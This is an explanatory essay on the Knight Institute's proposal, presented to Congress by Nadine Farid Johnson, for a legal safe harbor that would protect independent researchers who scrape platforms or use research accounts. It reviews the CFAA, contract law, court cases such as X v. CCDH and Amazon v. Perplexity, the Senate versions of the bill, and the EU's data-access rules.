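# Nadine Farid Johnson's case for a legal safe harbor for independent platform researchers

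## Who Farid Johnson is, and the legal risks of studying a platform without permission

Nadine Farid Johnson is the policy director of the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, a nonprofit that defends freedom of speech and of the press through lawsuits, research and public education. She wants Congress to pass a safe harbor for journalists and researchers who investigate online platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and X in the public interest. It would protect them from lawsuits and prosecution even when their methods violate a platform's terms of service (the contract a company sets for its users).

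She made the request to the Senate Commerce Committee on March 18, 2026, at a hearing on Section 230, the US law that protects online services from most liability for what their users post. In *Written Testimony of Nadine Farid Johnson* (2026), she told the senators that platforms generally ban the tools needed to study them at scale, and that researchers who use those tools anyway face civil and perhaps criminal liability. She offered the Institute's proposal as one model for fixing this.

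Her colleagues had begun the campaign in 2018, when the Knight Institute wrote to Facebook on behalf of five journalists and researchers, including Kashmir Hill, then a reporter at Gizmodo Media Group, and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. According to the Institute's summary, the letter asked Facebook to amend its terms so that public-interest investigators could collect public information automatically and open temporary research accounts. Facebook considered the idea for some months and refused. In January 2022 the Institute turned to Congress with a white paper, *A Safe Harbor for Platform Research*, by Alex Abdo, Ramya Krishnan, Stephanie Krent, Evan Welber Falcón and Andrew Keane Woods. The paper includes a draft bill, which three senators had by then copied almost word for word into their own draft, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act.

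Farid Johnson joined the Knight Institute after all this as its first policy director. The Institute announced that she would start in January. The year was almost certainly 2024, since the Institute gave its age as six years in an October 2022 press statement (Knight Institute, 2022) and as seven in the announcement. She came from PEN America, a free-expression organization, and had earlier been a US diplomat, a law professor, a patent litigator and the director of the ACLU of Kansas.

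### The tools

Scraping means collecting information from a website automatically. In February 2023 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that reports on hate speech and misinformation, published a study of ten accounts that Twitter had banned and then reinstated under Elon Musk. CCDH gathered 9,615 public tweets with SNScrape, a program that uses Twitter's own search function, and estimated that the ten accounts would earn the company up to $19 million a year in advertising. X Corp later sued CCDH, and these details come from the Northern District of California's ruling in that lawsuit, *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al* (2024).

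Scraping captures public content, but it is less useful for finding out what a platform's algorithm shows one person but not another. For that, researchers have turned to research accounts, which they create only to study how a platform behaves and keep only as long as necessary. A project called TheirTube ran six of these accounts, each imitating a YouTube user with a different political outlook, and showed how the site's video recommendations diverged.

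Researchers can instead ask real users to share what a platform shows them, often through a browser extension. This is called data donation. The news organization The Markup paid Facebook users to browse with its Citizen Browser, which recorded what appeared on their screens. It found that Facebook was still recommending political groups after promising to stop.

### What a researcher risks

Legally, the mildest sanction is suspension. A platform can close an account without going to court or showing any harm. A researcher who loses an account may also lose access to the company's official data tools, if they depend on it.

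A suit for breach of contract is more serious. Users accept a platform's terms by clicking and can't negotiate them. Facebook's terms, as the Knight Institute paper described them in 2022, barred automated collection without permission, accounts used solely for research, and helping anyone else do either. They were also written to bind people who had already left the site. A researcher could argue in court that such terms are unenforceable against public-interest work because they offend public policy, but few have the money or courage to test that argument.

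The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against unauthorized access to computers, carries criminal as well as civil penalties. States have their own versions, and plaintiffs often sue under both. The CFAA covers outsiders who get information by deliberately entering a computer "without authorization", and people who are allowed in but whose use of the computer "exceeds authorized access". The second phrase has caused most of the trouble, because the Justice Department and some platforms have at times read it to cover people who were allowed to log in but broke a rule about how to use the site.

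The Supreme Court narrowed that reading in Van Buren v. United States (2021), which involved a police officer who had searched a license-plate database in return for money. The Court held that a person exceeds authorized access by taking information from parts of a computer that are off-limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases. Under this "gates-up-or-down" inquiry, a user's reasons don't matter if they are allowed into that part of the computer. The officer was allowed to use the database, so he had not exceeded authorized access, even though his purpose was improper.

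The test strongly suggests that someone who scrapes posts any logged-in user can read is not liable. But in footnote 8 the Court declined to decide whether only technological barriers count as gates, or whether contracts and policies can too. This omission matters a great deal to researchers, because many of the barriers they face are in the terms of service. A platform's lawyers could also reword those terms to resemble limits on access. As the Institute points out, "you may not collect data by automated means" restricts what a user does, while "you may not access this site if you collect data by automated means" at least looks like a restriction on entry.

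The Justice Department once indicated, in testimony that a federal court discussed in Sandvig v. Barr (2020), that it could charge people for violating a website's terms even where the harm was trivial. In May 2022 it announced a policy under which such violations do not by themselves warrant federal charges. The policy only guides federal prosecutors, so companies can still sue, and the department can change it.

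### Some hard cases

A researcher's script may run into a rate limit, which caps how many pages a visitor can request in a given time, or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. Both are technological barriers, so even a court that ignored contracts might find a closed gate. But neither barrier keeps information from anyone, since the same researcher could read the same pages slowly by hand. The answer seems to depend on whether a gate governs only who may see something or also how they may see it, which Van Buren does not settle. The Knight Institute authors also leave the question open.

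Using an account under an invented name looks safer, at least under the CFAA. Facebook's terms required users to give the name they use in everyday life, but anyone could open an account. A researcher who looks only at what every account holder can see hasn't bypassed a barrier, because they could have seen the same material under their own name. Their position would be weaker if they sent friend requests to read posts meant for friends. Even if the researcher is safe under the CFAA, the false name plainly breaches their contract with Facebook.

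If a platform writes to a researcher to withdraw permission, the letter probably changes little for pages open to the whole internet. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, ruled in hiQ v. LinkedIn (2022) that the CFAA likely does not bar scraping a public website against its owner's wishes (Crocker, *Scraping Public Websites (Still) Isn’t a Crime, Court of Appeals Declares*, Electronic Frontier Foundation, 2022). Precedent is less favorable to researchers who collect data behind a login. In Facebook v. Power Ventures, the same court had earlier held a company liable for operating on Facebook without authorization. In March 2026, a district judge relied on that case to stop the AI company Perplexity from running its shopping assistant inside Amazon customers' accounts. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026),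 the judge reasoned that Perplexity had continued after a cease-and-desist letter and that the customers' consent could not replace Amazon's.

The Ninth Circuit threw out that injunction on August 4, 2026, in *Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026). The decision depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers, because a defendant must have done so to be liable. Earlier cases had mostly taken access for granted. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the panel found the customer had accessed them. The customer's browser sent the requests to Amazon, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, and the assistant was a tool. MediaPost reported that the court left the ruling in place in September.

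This reasoning may help data donation. A browser extension also runs on the user's machine, so the volunteer, not the university that wrote the extension, would be the one accessing Facebook. That is an inference, and a cautious lawyer would not rely on it heavily. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the panel kept its opinion narrow and disclaimed its application to other facts and other laws. The ruling also doesn't help people who scrape from their own computers or run research accounts, since they access the platform themselves. Because the panel decided the case on access, it did not have to decide whether a cease-and-desist letter makes further access unauthorized.

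### The Ad Observer dispute

Facebook's dispute with two researchers at New York University shows how a platform can obstruct research without going to court. Damon McCoy, a professor at the university's Tandon School of Engineering, and Laura Edelson, then a doctoral candidate there, studied disinformation in Facebook advertising. Facebook's public Ad Library had an interface for researchers, but it covered only ads about social issues, elections or politics and left out how advertisers had targeted them. So McCoy and Edelson built Ad Observer, a browser plug-in that let Facebook users donate the ads they saw, along with limited, anonymous information about the targeting. The data exposed substantial flaws in how Facebook enforced its rules on political ads. The team's studies also showed that the Ad Library interface, which Facebook presented as comprehensive, missed tens of thousands of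 political ads.

In the fall of 2020 Facebook sent the researchers a cease-and-desist letter, citing the clause against collecting data by automated means without prior permission. Facebook had earlier sent Gizmodo a similar letter over a tool that let people study its friend recommendations, even though the tool kept the data on users' computers unless they chose to share it. McCoy and Edelson declined to switch the plug-in off. Facebook then suspended their accounts, and by August 2021 they had described the suspension in the New York Times.

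When Facebook suspended their accounts, the researchers also lost access to the Ad Library interface and to CrowdTangle, Facebook's tool for tracking how users engage with posts. Facebook had objected to data that users volunteered, but the suspension cut off data that the company itself supplied. The Knight Institute represents both researchers in the dispute, so its account is an advocate's. Still, the sequence of letter, refusal and suspension shows that Facebook could cut off the researchers without having to persuade a judge that its terms were enforceable or that anyone had suffered harm.

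### X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate

X, as Twitter was by then called, sued CCDH on July 31, 2023, over the February report and two earlier publications. CCDH had scraped tweets, which X called a breach of the terms the group accepted when it opened an account in 2019. X also alleged that CCDH had used a paying subscriber's login to search a database of X posts held by Brandwatch, a social media analytics company. X based its CFAA claim only on the Brandwatch searches. It said that advertisers had paused their spending after reading CCDH's work, and asked for at least tens of millions of dollars.

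Judge Charles Breyer dismissed X's case on March 25, 2024, writing, "This case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech." He struck the contract claim under California's anti-SLAPP statute, which lets defendants seek early dismissal of meritless suits over speech on public issues.

The judge decided the contract claim on a narrow ground, damages. He did not reach CCDH's arguments that it had not breached the anti-scraping term and that the term, if it applied, violated public policy. Contract law compensates for losses that the parties could have foreseen when they made the agreement, and in 2019 CCDH could not have foreseen that Musk would buy Twitter, reinstate banned accounts and lose advertisers over a report about them. The losses also resulted from the report, not the scraping. X conceded at the hearing that it had alleged no damages that would have arisen if CCDH had scraped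 the tweets and never published. The judge held that to recover for what CCDH published, X would have had to sue for defamation and meet the First Amendment's strict requirements, which it had chosen not to do.

X offered to amend its complaint to claim the cost of engineers' time and new anti-scraping measures. The judge refused, partly because the scraping was so small. He reasoned that X didn't need a large investigation to understand how someone collected 9,615 public tweets through the site's own search tool, when the collector had described its method in a public report. He contrasted this with large-scale commercial scraping, which can burden a company's servers. That distinction helped CCDH, but it is less reassuring for a university team that wants ten million posts. Such a team might impose real costs on a platform, and might have joined after the platform added those costs to its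 terms.

The CFAA claim failed because X did not show the kind of loss the statute requires. A civil plaintiff must show at least $5,000 in losses, and the judge read Van Buren to require that they come from technological harm, such as corrupted files. X had spent money on an internal investigation and lawyers, and the servers in question belonged to Brandwatch. The ruling therefore gives researchers a useful defense against civil CFAA claims in general, but it leaves open whether scraping a platform against its terms violates the statute.

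X appealed. In a November 2024 reply brief, quoted in MLex's *X Corp. moves to revive data-scraping case* (2024), the company complained that the judge had converted its "vanilla" contract and interference claims into a defamation claim it had never made. X also maintains that CCDH is an activist organization and was not gathering news, according to MediaPost's *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers*. The Ninth Circuit heard argument on September 30, 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* described skeptical judges, with one questioning the contract damages and another doubting that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information. The case was still undecided in early December 2026, according to the Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* page. The Institute filed briefs in both courts arguing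 that enforcing the terms against public-interest research would violate public policy, the question Judge Breyer did not decide.

### Contract law since 2024

Platforms have lost other scraping cases on other grounds. In 2024, Meta and X failed in contract claims against Bright Data, a company that scrapes and sells web data, as Rub recounts in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*. The judge in the X case held that federal copyright law displaced X's claims, because users own their posts and X cannot use a contract to give itself something like a copyright in them. That makes the X ruling potentially the broader of the two. If other courts agreed, the contract risk to researchers would shrink a great deal.

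Other courts may well not follow the decision. Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View* (2024) called it arguably a significant departure from many years of case law, and noted that it rested partly on X having only a non-exclusive license to the posts. It would presumably be less help to a researcher who collects material that copyright does not cover, or who breaks a rule against false names. Companies have also sued under copyright law itself. Google accused the scraping company SerpApi of bypassing technological safeguards to copy its search results. A California federal judge dismissed the complaint, though the title of Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now* suggests that Google may get another try.

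Legal advice to a researcher at the end of 2026 would therefore be more encouraging than in 2018, but still conditional. Collecting public pages probably does not violate the CFAA, at least in the Ninth Circuit. A platform that sues for breach of contract will struggle to recover money for bad publicity. But most of the rulings behind this advice come from trial judges or a single appeals court, and several depend on the facts of a commercial dispute. Courts have not settled whether a platform may enforce a no-scraping clause against a public-interest researcher.

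### How much research the risk has stopped

The case for a safe harbor depends on the claim that this uncertainty changes what journalists and researchers do. According to the Knight Institute paper, they have altered investigations to stay within the terms, which made the investigations less valuable, and have abandoned some projects entirely. The paper includes no figures. Abandoned projects are hard to count, but the Knight Institute also represents researchers in these disputes.

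In a footnote to his opinion, Judge Breyer quoted a brief by civil liberties groups, which cited a November 2023 Reuters report on a survey of 167 academics and researchers. Respondents reported that they or others had diverted, stalled or canceled more than 100 studies of X, and over half of those interviewed said they feared that X would sue them over their findings or data.

The survey is decent evidence that the fear is widespread among people who study X, but much weaker evidence of how much research the law has prevented. Researchers with a canceled project had more reason to answer, and a diverted study may still have produced something worth having. According to the Reuters headline, X's restructuring also curtailed research, so some of those studies may have stopped for reasons that protection from lawsuits wouldn't fix. The survey also covered only X, a few months after the company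 had sued a nonprofit for tens of millions of dollars, so how far the same fear holds back research on YouTube or TikTok is unknown.

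## What the proposed safe harbor would and would not protect

The draft bill in the Knight Institute paper would give people immunity from civil claims and criminal charges for collecting certain information from a platform, if they collect it for a newsgathering or research project that meets the bill's conditions. The bill defines a "platform" as any digital service where two or more users interact in public over the internet, which includes small hobby forums as well as Facebook. The immunity covers only the collecting, so a platform could still sue a researcher for defamation if the published report contained damaging falsehoods.

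### The conditions

A project must stick to "covered information", which includes anything publicly available, even if people have to log in to see it. It also includes ads, the advertisers' names, and whatever the platform tells users about how advertisers chose their audiences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could add other categories if it decided that collecting them would not unduly burden users' privacy.

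The researcher must also use a "covered method" of collection. The FTC would define the term, but its definition would have to include scraping, data donation and research accounts.

The safe harbor would protect a project only if its purpose is to inform the general public about matters of public concern and nobody uses the collected information for anything else. These requirements overlap, but they exclude different people. A data broker would fail the purpose requirement from the start. Someone who starts an honest study and later sells the data would meet that requirement but violate the limit on use. The proposal is meant to deny protection to investigations that look well-intentioned but turn out to be malicious.

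Researchers would have to take reasonable measures, specified by the FTC, to protect users' privacy. These measures would have to guard against theft and accidental disclosure, and limit the publication of details that make someone easy to identify, unless that person has agreed to it or is a public official or public figure. The draft also forbids researchers to give the data to a government entity, or to use it to help with government surveillance or provide the government with any other service.

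The draft lets researchers use accounts that mislead the platform, as research accounts nearly always do, because they add a customer who doesn't exist to the platform's records. But researchers must take reasonable measures to avoid misleading the platform's users, and the project must not materially burden the platform's technical operation.

### Who could claim the protection, and who would decide

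The safe harbor would protect anyone whose project meets its conditions, so a retired engineer would have the same protection as a tenured professor. The authors favor this approach because people without formal credentials do a great deal of useful research and journalism, and because "journalist" is hard to define. They argue that if platforms or the government could decide who counts as a journalist, they could use that power against their critics, which would undermine the safe harbor. A narrow legal definition might also violate the First Amendment.

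Nobody could assure researchers beforehand that a project qualifies for the safe harbor. They would have to judge that for themselves and, if a platform sued, prove to a court that they had met the conditions. The authors expect platforms to complain informally before suing, and some researchers to end up defending their projects to the companies they are studying. The draft does not provide for quick dismissal or recovery of legal fees. A researcher with an excellent defense might still have to pay a lawyer to present it, so the safe harbor would reduce the fear of litigation without removing it.

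The protection's scope would also depend on the FTC, which would have 180 days to define covered information, covered methods, reasonable privacy measures, reasonable measures against misleading users, and material burden. The authors argue that the FTC can do this better than Congress because platforms differ in design and keep changing. Until the FTC acted, researchers could only guess how many page requests an hour amount to a material burden. Platforms with more than 100 million monthly users would report to the FTC each year on whether the rules on privacy and on misleading users were working.

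### How the Senate versions differ

The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act (PATA) began as a draft in 2021. Senators introduced it in 2022 and again, with minor changes, in June 2023, according to Tech Policy Press' *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act Reintroduced in Senate*. Most of the U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2023) sets up a program largely unrelated to the Institute's idea. Platforms would have to provide data for research projects approved by the National Science Foundation, and only researchers at US universities and nonprofits could apply. The FTC would review their findings for personal information and trade secrets before publication. The safe harbor, in section 8, requires neither an affiliation nor anyone's approval.

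Section 8 repeats most of the Institute's text but drops the ban on giving data to the government. The senators had already left it out of their first draft, as the Knight Institute paper mentions in a footnote. Elsewhere, the 2023 bill forbids government entities to seek data that researchers receive through the National Science Foundation program, so it is odd that data researchers collect themselves gets no similar protection. The omission may matter less than it seems, because Section 8 still limits the use of the data to informing the public, and it would be hard to argue that handing a dataset to the police does that. But the Institute's draft has the same limit, and the Institute evidently thought an explicit ban was worth adding.

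The 2023 bill also covers fewer platforms. It applies only to services that have at least 50 million monthly users in the United States and exist mainly to show people one another's content and deliver ads. The user threshold makes sense for the data-sharing program, which would be expensive for a small company to comply with, but it is harder to justify for the safe harbor, which requires little of a platform beyond an annual report. Section 8 would not protect a researcher who scraped a small extremist forum, though such a forum may be just as important to study.

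In 2025 Senator Chris Coons, PATA's lead sponsor, also drafted the safe harbor as an amendment to the STOP CSAM Act. According to a supporter's statement in the Congressional Record, that bill would let victims sue tech platforms and app stores that promote or aid online child sexual exploitation. The U.S. Senate text of the amendment would bar only suits by a platform or its owner or operator. Users could still sue a researcher who collected their posts, and so could another company whose database the researcher had searched, such as Brandwatch in the CCDH case.

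Under the amendment, collecting covered information by a covered method would not, on its own, count as accessing a platform "without authorization" or exceeding "authorized access", the terms the CFAA uses. This wouldn't bar prosecution outright, but for research that met the conditions, it would largely settle whether breaking a platform's terms can violate the CFAA, and it should protect researchers from prosecutors as well as companies. The clause applies only where an accusation rests "solely" on the collection, so a platform might argue that a researcher who defeated a CAPTCHA had done something more.

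Coons's amendment also differed on government access. It would bar federal, state and local agencies from forcing a researcher who qualified for the safe harbor to hand over information about a person for an investigation of that person. The protection does not seem to cover a subpoena in an investigation of the platform itself or a demand from a private litigant.

The amendment leaves less for regulators to decide. It defines public information in detail, excluding biometric and genetic information, obscene images, and intimate images that the researcher knows to be nonconsensual. The Secretary of Commerce, not the FTC, would write the remaining rules, including those on misleading users and burdening the platform, but could not further define "journalism" or "matters of public concern". This restriction partly addresses the Institute's concern about letting the government decide who is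 a journalist, which is more pressing when a member of the president's Cabinet writes the rules.

| | Institute's draft, 2022 | PATA, 2023 | Coons amendment, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal action it would stop | Any civil claim or criminal charge over the collecting | Any civil claim or criminal charge over the collecting | Suits by the platform, and claims or charges of unauthorized access |
| Platforms | Any service where users interact publicly | Services with at least 50 million monthly US users | Any public-facing service that is predominantly a forum for users' content |
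| Government access | Researchers may not provide data to government | No separate rule | Agencies may not compel data about an individual they are investigating |
| Rule-maker and deadline | FTC, 180 days | FTC, one year | Secretary of Commerce, 180 days |

The Senate Judiciary Committee sent the STOP CSAM Act to the full Senate with an amendment on June 26, 2025, according to the bill's official record (U.S. Senate, *Strengthening Transparency and Obligations to Protect Children Suffering from Abuse and Mistreatment*, 2025). The record doesn't show whether the committee voted on Coons's text. Coons was still trying to pass a safe harbor that December, when he and Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, introduced S. 3292, the *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025).

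The safe harbor in S. 3292 appears to follow the amendment more closely than the 2023 bill. PolicyRisk's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, a summary on a bill-tracking site, describes protection from lawsuits by platforms and lists the same kinds of excluded material as the amendment. PolicySoup's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, another summary, describes a safe harbor for collecting publicly available information by automated means or through research accounts. Senator Chris Coons's office described the protection more loosely in a January 2026 press release, which promised protection from liability for automatically collecting "public-facing platform information" under various privacy safeguards. These descriptions don't establish whether the bill also protects researchers from prosecution or from suits by users, which would depend on its exact wording. According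 to PolicyRisk, S. 3292 keeps the threshold of 50 million US users, which the amendment did not have.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and PolicyRisk lists no votes on it. Its only new cosponsor there since December 2025 is Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican. On August 5, 2026, the committee advanced several technology bills, including the Kids Online Safety Act. CCDH (2026) did not include PATA among the bills it urged Congress to pass before the end of the year, even though CCDH is a defendant in a scraping lawsuit. If Congress does not pass PATA before its current term ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

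### Twelve accounts that pretend to be 14

Suppose a university team wants to know what a large video platform recommends to young teenagers. The team opens twelve accounts with a stated age of 14, plays videos on them on a fixed schedule, and uses a script to record the public videos the platform recommends. This design is realistic, since CCDH tested ChatGPT with accounts posing as 13-year-olds. It found harmful content in 53% of 1,200 responses to 60 harmful prompts.

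The method fits easily within the Institute's draft, which covers both research accounts and automated collection. The accounts must exist solely for the study, so a researcher shouldn't use one for personal viewing, and the team must stop using them once they are no longer needed for it.

Whether the draft covers the information the team collects is slightly less clear. Each video is public, since anyone with an account can watch it. But the team mostly wants to know which videos the platform chose for a 14-year-old and in what order, and nobody else sees that feed. A platform's lawyer could argue that a personalized feed is not publicly available information. The Institute clearly meant to protect this kind of study, because its paper cites accounts that test how platforms respond to users of different perceived races, genders and political ideologies. Under the draft, the FTC could settle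 the point when it defined covered information. The Coons amendment settles it in the text by including public information that a platform recommends to a research account, and it lists accounts designed to observe what platforms show to minors.

The team would easily meet the purpose requirement if it intends to publish, because what platforms show children is clearly a matter of public concern. It must then use the recordings only for that purpose, which would presumably still allow other academics to check the findings.

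Privacy takes more work, because many of the people in the videos will be teenagers. The team should encrypt the recordings, discard usernames and comments it doesn't need, and blur faces in anything it publishes. A famous performer might count as a public figure, but a 15-year-old with forty followers would not. The Institute's draft would let the team publish identifying details with that teenager's consent, but under the amendment only an adult can consent, so the team would have to leave those details out.

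Researchers could avoid misleading other users by using the accounts to watch videos without commenting, sending messages or following private individuals. They would still give the platform a false age, which probably breaches its terms, but the safe harbor is meant to excuse that kind of breach. Using twelve accounts to watch videos at a normal human pace would not materially burden a service built for millions of people.

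So the study should qualify, with one exception under the amendment. The amendment's definition of public information excludes obscene images, so if the platform recommended an obscene video to a 14-year-old's account, the team would have no protection for recording the video. It might have to write down that the video appeared and keep no copy, even though the recommendation would probably be the study's most important finding.

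### Changing the facts

If the accounts sent friend requests to real teenagers and recorded posts that only friends can see, the team would lose protection for collecting those posts. They are not publicly available in any ordinary sense, and the amendment explicitly excludes posts that a user, or a default setting, has restricted to a specific audience. An audience limited only by age or country doesn't count as specific, so a video restricted to adults would still be public. The team would also be misleading the teenagers who accepted the requests. Whether it also lost protection for collecting the public videos might depend on whether it had used the same accounts for both.

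Data donation would only partly solve this problem. A teenager who installs the team's browser extension can agree to share their own feed, but their friends have not agreed. The 2023 bill would direct the FTC to require that researchers avoid collecting, without a user's consent, nonpublic information that readily identifies that user, and this requirement would also cover the friends.

Next, suppose the team notices an adult leaving predatory comments under children's videos and gives the recordings to the police. The Institute's draft has no exception for reporting a crime, so the team would apparently lose its protection for doing something most people would approve of. Under the amendment, the police could not force the team to hand over information about the commenter, but if the team volunteered it, a platform could argue that the team had disclosed the data for a purpose other than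 informing the public. The draft's wording could also cause trouble for a professor at a state university, which is arguably a government entity. On a very literal reading, storing data on the university's servers might count as providing it to one.

None of the versions requires a project to be noncommercial, and newspapers are businesses too. The study could still qualify with a toy company's funding if the team published its findings and the company received only a credit. If the team gave the company the recordings to plan its advertising, the team would break the limit on use. A private briefing for the company before publication is a less clear case, and a court would probably consider what the company did with the information.

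The limit on use also continues after the study ends. Both the Institute's draft and the amendment require that the information not be used for other purposes, but neither specifies whether this covers use by people outside the research team. If the team published an anonymized dataset and a marketing firm downloaded it, a platform could argue that the team had lost its protection, though a court might well refuse to blame researchers for what a stranger did. A careful team would probably release the data only to people who agreed to the same restriction.

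Finally, if the team does everything right and the platform still deletes all twelve accounts, the safe harbor does not entitle the team to get them back. It is a defense against legal action, and the Institute deliberately left platforms free to keep their technical barriers and build new ones, so that they can protect users from commercial scrapers and others outside the safe harbor. Under the safe harbor, Facebook could therefore still have suspended the Ad Observer researchers' accounts.

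The team could try again with new accounts. According to the authors, the safe harbor would protect researchers who get past technical barriers if they meet its other conditions. The authors add that many researchers can get past these barriers in practice because they work on a smaller scale than commercial scrapers. That is plausible for twelve accounts but much less so for a project that needs millions of posts, and the authors give no figures. The platform could also delete the new accounts, and the team would have no legal remedy.

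Under the data-sharing program in the 2023 version of PATA, by contrast, a platform could end an approved researcher's access to data for an ongoing project only if it reasonably believed that the researcher was breaking the privacy or security rules. The platform would have to tell the FTC, which would review the decision. This rule applies only to data the platform supplies under the program, so it would not restore the twelve accounts.

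## Farid Johnson's argument to Congress and the objections to it

Farid Johnson argues that the public needs to know how platforms shape what people see and say. She says that studying this at scale takes tools that the platforms' terms forbid, and that the threat of liability deters people from using those tools. In her view, Congress can remove the threat while still protecting users' privacy.

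In her testimony, Farid Johnson said the public needs this knowledge to hold platforms accountable and to make informed choices about which networks to join. At the hearing, Senator Tammy Baldwin asked her when a platform's design decisions count as expression protected by the First Amendment. Farid Johnson answered that the courts were still working this out, and that waiting for them was "almost like a game of whack-a-mole", according to the transcript published by Tech Policy Press (Lima-Strong, 2026). She thought Congress would get closer to the root causes by protecting researchers and limiting the data that platforms collect.

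A safe harbor would supply only some of this knowledge. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for families suing social media companies, told the senators that his firm had just finished a trial in which it presented the companies' internal documents. He said the documents showed that the companies had intentionally addicted children. Researchers who scrape a platform can record what it shows a 14-year-old, but they cannot obtain internal documents showing what its executives knew.

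Farid Johnson has added little to her colleagues' evidence that legal risk deters researchers. When Senators Coons and Cassidy introduced the current version of PATA, she said in a Knight First Amendment Institute statement that researchers still work "under the threat of serious legal liability, and the public suffers for it". She gave no figures, so this premise still depends on accounts of abandoned projects and the survey of people who study X. Most objections concern the other two premises, that researchers need the forbidden tools and that Congress can protect researchers without exposing users.

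### Telling good research from bad

When Facebook refused the Knight Institute's 2018 request, it conceded that its terms "sometimes get in the way of" public-interest research, but said it could not distinguish good-faith from bad-faith uses of the tools. This account comes from the Institute, Facebook's opponent in the dispute, but the worry is reasonable, because a script that copies ten thousand profiles sends Facebook's servers much the same requests whether a researcher or a stalker wrote it.

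The Institute replies that lawmakers already make this distinction for more sensitive data. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, the main US law on medical privacy, allows research on patients' records, mostly with their consent but sometimes without it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also makes an exception for scientific research. These examples show that a law can separate research from other uses, but they are weaker support for the Institute's proposal than they seem. A US hospital usually needs a review board's approval before it can share identifiable records for research without patients' consent, and the safe harbor has no such step.

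A better answer to Facebook is that under a legislative safe harbor, a judge would decide who qualified. Under the 2018 request, the company would have had to decide that itself. The legislative safe harbor would stop Facebook only from suing people who had met the conditions.

That may reassure Facebook's lawyers more than its users. The authors acknowledge that platforms have good reasons to restrict scraping in general, citing Cambridge Analytica and Clearview AI. Clearview copied billions of photographs from public web pages to build a facial recognition service, which it sells to police. It would fail several of the Institute's conditions. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, is the harder case. It obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an academic's quiz app, which most of them had never installed. The academic had presented the project as research. Under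 the safe harbor he would have lost any protection once he passed the data to the consultancy, but by then no court could have undone the disclosure.

So the safe harbor's conditions would punish misuse more reliably than they would prevent it. But the same is true of terms of service, which did not stop Clearview. People who intend to break the law gain little from a defense they would have to prove in court. The additional risk comes mainly from honest researchers who would collect more data if they felt safer, and might store it badly. The size of that risk would depend on the security rules regulators wrote and whether researchers followed them.

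The authors also point out that research can protect privacy. Using the friend-recommendation tool that Facebook tried to shut down, Gizmodo's journalists found that Facebook was using "shadow profile" data, contact details it held about people who had not supplied them. Facebook had recommended sex workers to their clients as friends, even though the workers had carefully kept their two identities separate. Researchers at Princeton and Northeastern found that Facebook was targeting ads with phone numbers that users had provided only to secure their accounts. A strict ban on unapproved research would have made both practices harder to discover.

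### Would disclosure be enough?

If platforms had to hand over the data, researchers might not need the forbidden tools. The Institute's authors favor mandatory disclosure, but give five reasons why it cannot replace independent collection:

- Platforms share too little. Facebook's CrowdTangle showed how many people had reacted to a post but not how many had seen it.
- The data has gaps and errors. Facebook admitted to major errors in a dataset it had prepared for Social Science One, a partnership with academics.
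- It arrives late. The first data from that partnership took almost two years, and several funders withdrew.
- Platforms can take it away. After CrowdTangle data produced a run of bad press, Facebook broke up the team that developed it.
- Researchers need some way to check that a platform has given them everything it promised.

Most of these examples involve one company sharing data voluntarily. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) instead requires very large platforms to let researchers use data that is already publicly accessible, which the platforms mostly do through official APIs. Since October 29, 2025, researchers have also been able to ask national regulators to vet them for access to other data, according to RPC's *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules* (2026). The Weizenbaum Institute gives personalized recommendation histories and internal documents as examples of this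 other data.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tested the official interfaces for public data in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*. They ran two research accounts, one on Instagram before the 2024 US election and one on TikTok before the 2025 German election, and recorded more than 4,000 recommended posts. When they looked for the same posts through the official interfaces, they found about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts.

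The Instagram figure is out of date. For much of the study, Meta gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, which excluded 49% of the posts the research account had seen. Meta cut the threshold to 1,000 followers in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. The latest threshold would exclude about 2.5% of the same posts. Bekavac and Mayer take the changes as proof that Meta can define "public" however it likes. The changes also show that official access can improve a great deal, perhaps partly because regulators were pressing for it.

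Other gaps will be harder to close. A new TikTok video can take up to 48 hours to reach the research interface, so one that TikTok removes within a day may never appear there. When Bekavac and Mayer rechecked the TikTok posts they had collected in March 2025, 54% of the political ones were still online, compared with 79% of the rest. TikTok also requires researchers to refresh their datasets at least every 30 days and delete anything the interface no longer offers, so someone studying what TikTok takes down would have to delete much of the evidence.

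The study covers only two accounts, both set up to seek out political posts, so the percentages might differ for an ordinary user. But it strongly supports the Institute's argument about verification, because Bekavac and Mayer could measure what the official tools left out only by collecting the feeds independently. They acknowledge that their method may conflict with the platforms' research terms.

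Vetted access has started slowly. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe applying for TikTok data on paid political content after Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator refused them in February 2026, finding that they had failed five of seven criteria. Although they worked full time at universities, they had not proved that they were eligible researchers, because their documents were in the wrong language. They blame themselves for much of this, since they applied before the guidance came out and treated a legal procedure like a grant application. They warn other researchers that the process will not meet the general need for data.

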